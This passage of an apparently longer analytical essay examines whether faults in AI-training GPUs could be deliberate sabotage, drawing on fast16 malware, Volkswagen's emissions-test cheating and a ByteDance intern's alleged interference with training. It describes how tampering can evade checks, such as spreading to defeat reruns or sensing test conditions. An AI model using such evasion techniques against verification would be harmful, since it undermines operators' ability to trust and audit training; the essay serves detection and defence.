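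The older malware fast16 is closer to silent data corruption, because it made computers calculate wrongly. In April, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) described code from 2005 that altered certain engineering programs as Windows loaded them. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which simulate events such as crashes and explosions. It also found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives compressing a material to densities that suggested uranium, as in nuclear weapons research. Albright told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran, though he couldn't exclude other countries. Nobody has established who wrote the code.

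The tampering was gradual. In LS-DYNA, it began only once the simulated density passed a threshold, then reduced the calculated stress linearly, down to 1% of its true value at twice the threshold. A simulation that went 5% past the threshold therefore got stress values about 5% too low. Albright thought engineers would probably not have found changes of 1 to 5% unusual.

An engineer who doubts a result may run the calculation again on another computer. fast16 copied itself across the local network to defeat that check, creating a deliberate common-mode fault in which the second computer was likely to give the same wrong answer. SentinelOne notes that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have exposed it.

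The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. The malware had tailored code for up to ten builds of the simulation software, and Symantec found that the attackers had apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers blamed the new version and went back to the old one, so the attackers added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If the explanation is right, the engineers suspected the software, as ByteDance's engineers do when a GPU fails, and had no reason to look for an intruder.

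No public account says that the victims ever found fast16. Its name appeared in 2017 in leaked files from the US National Security Agency, on a list of programs that the agency's operators were supposed to leave alone. A researcher at SentinelOne found a sample in 2019, and the analysis came out almost 21 years after the code was written. Even then, only one antivirus engine flagged the main program, and with limited confidence.

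A trojan in every GPU of one model would defeat a check that repeats the computation in the same way. But fast16 could identify from the simulation's settings what the engineers were simulating, which a tampered multiplier cannot do. The makers of fast16 could also adapt it when the engineers changed software. An attacker who controls firmware could do the same, but nobody can change a circuit after manufacture.

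### A car that behaved well in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected official emissions tests. According to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their full emission controls only during tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

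The affected models went back to the 2009 model year, and every one had passed its tests. Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found the gap in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted what the software did more than a year later, after regulators refused to approve new models.

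The road measurement worked because it avoided the signs the software used to recognise a test, such as a still steering wheel. On a GPU, a freshly reset chip or a fixed set of inputs could be such a sign. Checking real training work on other hardware is like measuring a car's emissions on the road. It is easier in one respect, because software can record a calculation's inputs and repeat it exactly, while no two car journeys are identical.

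Training is also harder to check because a small sample could easily miss a trojan that acts at one step in a thousand. Volkswagen's cars polluted heavily on almost every journey, so a few drives were enough to reveal it. The case also shows the risk of relying on a manufacturer's explanation. Volkswagen knew its engines better than any regulator did and had every reason to offer a harmless explanation. A chip designer that had planted a trojan, or employed someone who had, would be in the same position.

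### A person with access to the training cluster

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training in a research project, according to a company statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports that the suit alleges a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training large language models. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that a Beijing court had accepted the case and that ByteDance alleged tampering with code.

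The more dramatic details come from posts on Chinese social media, which Fortune (2024) summarised without confirming them. The posts claim that the intern planted code that altered parameters on a group of GPU machines, caused up to $10 million in damage and sat in meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance has not published a technical account of how it noticed the interference or how long that took, so we can learn little about detection from this case.

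It does show why access matters, because whoever attends the meetings learns which explanations the team is considering and can encourage the wrong ones. An insider who tampered with a GPU's voltage or firmware would have the same opportunity, but would also have to use an account or a machine, and access logs might record it. A trojan added at the design stage leaves no trace in the operator's logs, because the person responsible may never have been near the data centre.

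### What happens to a defective GPU

At ByteDance, engineers who see a loss spike or a crash usually start by checking the training code and the model's numerical stability. Zheng and colleagues call hardware a diagnosis of exclusion, which engineers usually reach only after they run out of software explanations. SDCHunter has cut this delay by replaying the failed work and locating the faulty GPU. The engineers then run the standard hardware diagnostics on that GPU and send it straight to repair if it fails. If it passes, they rerun the suspicious work on it many times until they can isolate a calculation that it reproducibly gets wrong.

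A GPU that fails the standard diagnostics therefore gets little further study, and one whose fault never recurs may not count as defective at all. This is sensible for a company that wants its cluster back, but neither procedure involves checking whether the fault was deliberate. The same is true of Google's practice of replacing most chips without diagnosing them.

In the cloud, a fault that appears only in a particular kind of work is harder to recognize because the evidence is split between the customer and the provider. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* describes a provider that tests a node after a customer's job ends, or when a customer returns the node because of a health warning. Nodes that fail stay out of production. The customer knows which job went wrong and the provider knows which node failed its tests, but neither can link the fault to the kind of work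 unless they share this information.

Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping a recording of the work that set off an alarm, so that engineers can replay it when they try to confirm a rare fault. The recording would also help someone investigating sabotage, because it contains the inputs that produced the wrong answer. The GPU itself is less dependable evidence, because reinstalling its firmware during repair could erase any tampering with it, and part of the wear on an aged circuit can reverse while the chip sits on a shelf.

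### Signs that a fault was deliberate

Accidental defects are common and deliberate ones are presumably very rare, so a single odd finding should not raise much suspicion of sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that one defective GPU in 10,000 was sabotaged, and that sabotage always produces some sign that accidental defects produce 1% of the time. Among 10,000 defective GPUs, about 100 accidental cases and the one sabotaged GPU would show the sign, so a GPU with the sign would have about a 1% chance of having been sabotaged. A second sign of the same strength would raise that chance to about 50%, but only if accidents did not tend to produce both signs together.

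#### Failures in one production lot

A foundry that altered one production run would leave faults concentrated in that run. If 10,000 GPUs come from 20 lots of equal size and one GPU in a thousand is defective, the average is half a defective GPU per lot. The chance that a particular lot has five or more is about one in 5,800, and the chance that any of the 20 does is about one in 290. An operator that recorded lot numbers could therefore notice a cluster after very few failures.

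But a cluster can have an innocent explanation, because manufacturing problems also affect whole lots. Albright and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the centrifuges. When a lot fails, it makes sense to send several of its chips for examination, but the failure is poor grounds for accusing anyone. A trojan in the design would produce no cluster, since it would be in every lot.

#### The same wrong answer on several chips

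Two unrelated random defects are unlikely to make two GPUs get the same calculation wrong in exactly the same bits. Failing in the same number formats is not enough to suggest a common cause. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs in six formats, and two of them failed in the same four formats and passed in the other two, even though the team regards such defects as independent.

Identical errors still point first to honest mistakes in something the chips share, such as the design or a software library. Intel's early Pentium processors gave the same wrong quotients for certain divisions in 1994 because a lookup table lacked some entries. Engineers could run the same instructions on another make of chip or in an emulator to tell whether the software or the chip is at fault. If only the original design fails, its designer has to explain the circuit responsible.

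ByteDance's engineers treat a failure that always occurs at the same point as a likely software bug, so they could easily misread this sign. A trojan triggered only by its input would cause a failure at the same point on every replay and on every GPU of that model.

#### Errors in one kind of work

Accidental faults are often so selective that a GPU fails only in one customer's training run, so that pattern alone is little reason to suspect sabotage. The kind of condition that triggers a fault is more informative than how narrow the condition is. A weak circuit path could plausibly fail for large numbers, or when a certain unit is hot. It is hard to think of an electrical reason why a multiplier would fail only after one exact 64-bit pattern, or only when a counter reached a certain value.

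The best evidence of fast16's purpose was the set of conditions that triggered its tampering. No software bug would plausibly check which explosive model a user had selected, wait for a particular density and then reduce the stress smoothly. Analysts could read those conditions in the code, but engineers examining a chip would have to infer them by varying the inputs around a known failure, which is slow and requires a failure they can reproduce.

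A fault that disappears when engineers look for it isn't strong evidence of sabotage either. Volkswagen programmed its cars to pollute less during emissions tests, but on two of ByteDance's defective GPUs, heavy monitoring lowered the error rate although no one had designed it to.

#### What the vendor can find

The chip's vendor can investigate further than the operator because it has the circuit design and the internal test structures. It could find out whether a wrong answer comes from a damaged wire, a slowed transistor, or gates that should not be there. For ByteDance's GPUs, however, Zheng and colleagues give the vendor's explanation, drifting resistance, in only one sentence of their paper and do not state how many GPUs the vendor examined or how.

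Some of their observations fit that explanation well. Error rates usually rose once a GPU began to fail, and one GPU that got every 64-bit multiplication test wrong also took 50 times as long as a healthy one. A trojan with a fixed trigger would not be expected to become slower or err more often over time, but a circuit altered to age early would. Signs of physical wear therefore make some kinds of sabotage less likely but leave others possible.

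If a fault may lie in the design, someone other than the vendor should also examine the chip. An operator could send an independent laboratory a second chip from the same lot and the recorded inputs, but the laboratory would still need the vendor's layout to tell an intended gate from an added one.

### No public case in an AI fleet

The published studies of Google's, Meta's and ByteDance's fleets report no deliberate faults, and no public finding of one in any other fleet of AI accelerators is widely known. This is weak evidence that none exists. Zheng and colleagues list environmental effects (such as cosmic rays), hardware bugs and wear as the typical causes of silent corruption, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* lists hardware faults, radiation and software bugs. Neither paper mentions sabotage as a possible cause. Researchers using these categories would probably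 assign a deliberate fault to one of them.

Companies also have little reason to publish a suspicion they can't prove, and a government that found such a fault might prefer to keep it secret. Even without secrecy, discovery can be slow. The early version of Stuxnet was on a public website for years before anyone knew what it was, and researchers took two decades to explain fast16, although its code could be copied and read.

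The detailed ByteDance studies are some evidence against sabotage, because engineers examined the GPUs much more closely than they would in a normal repair and reported nothing that wear or a manufacturing flaw couldn't explain. But one study covered only 23 GPUs and the other 13, all from one company.
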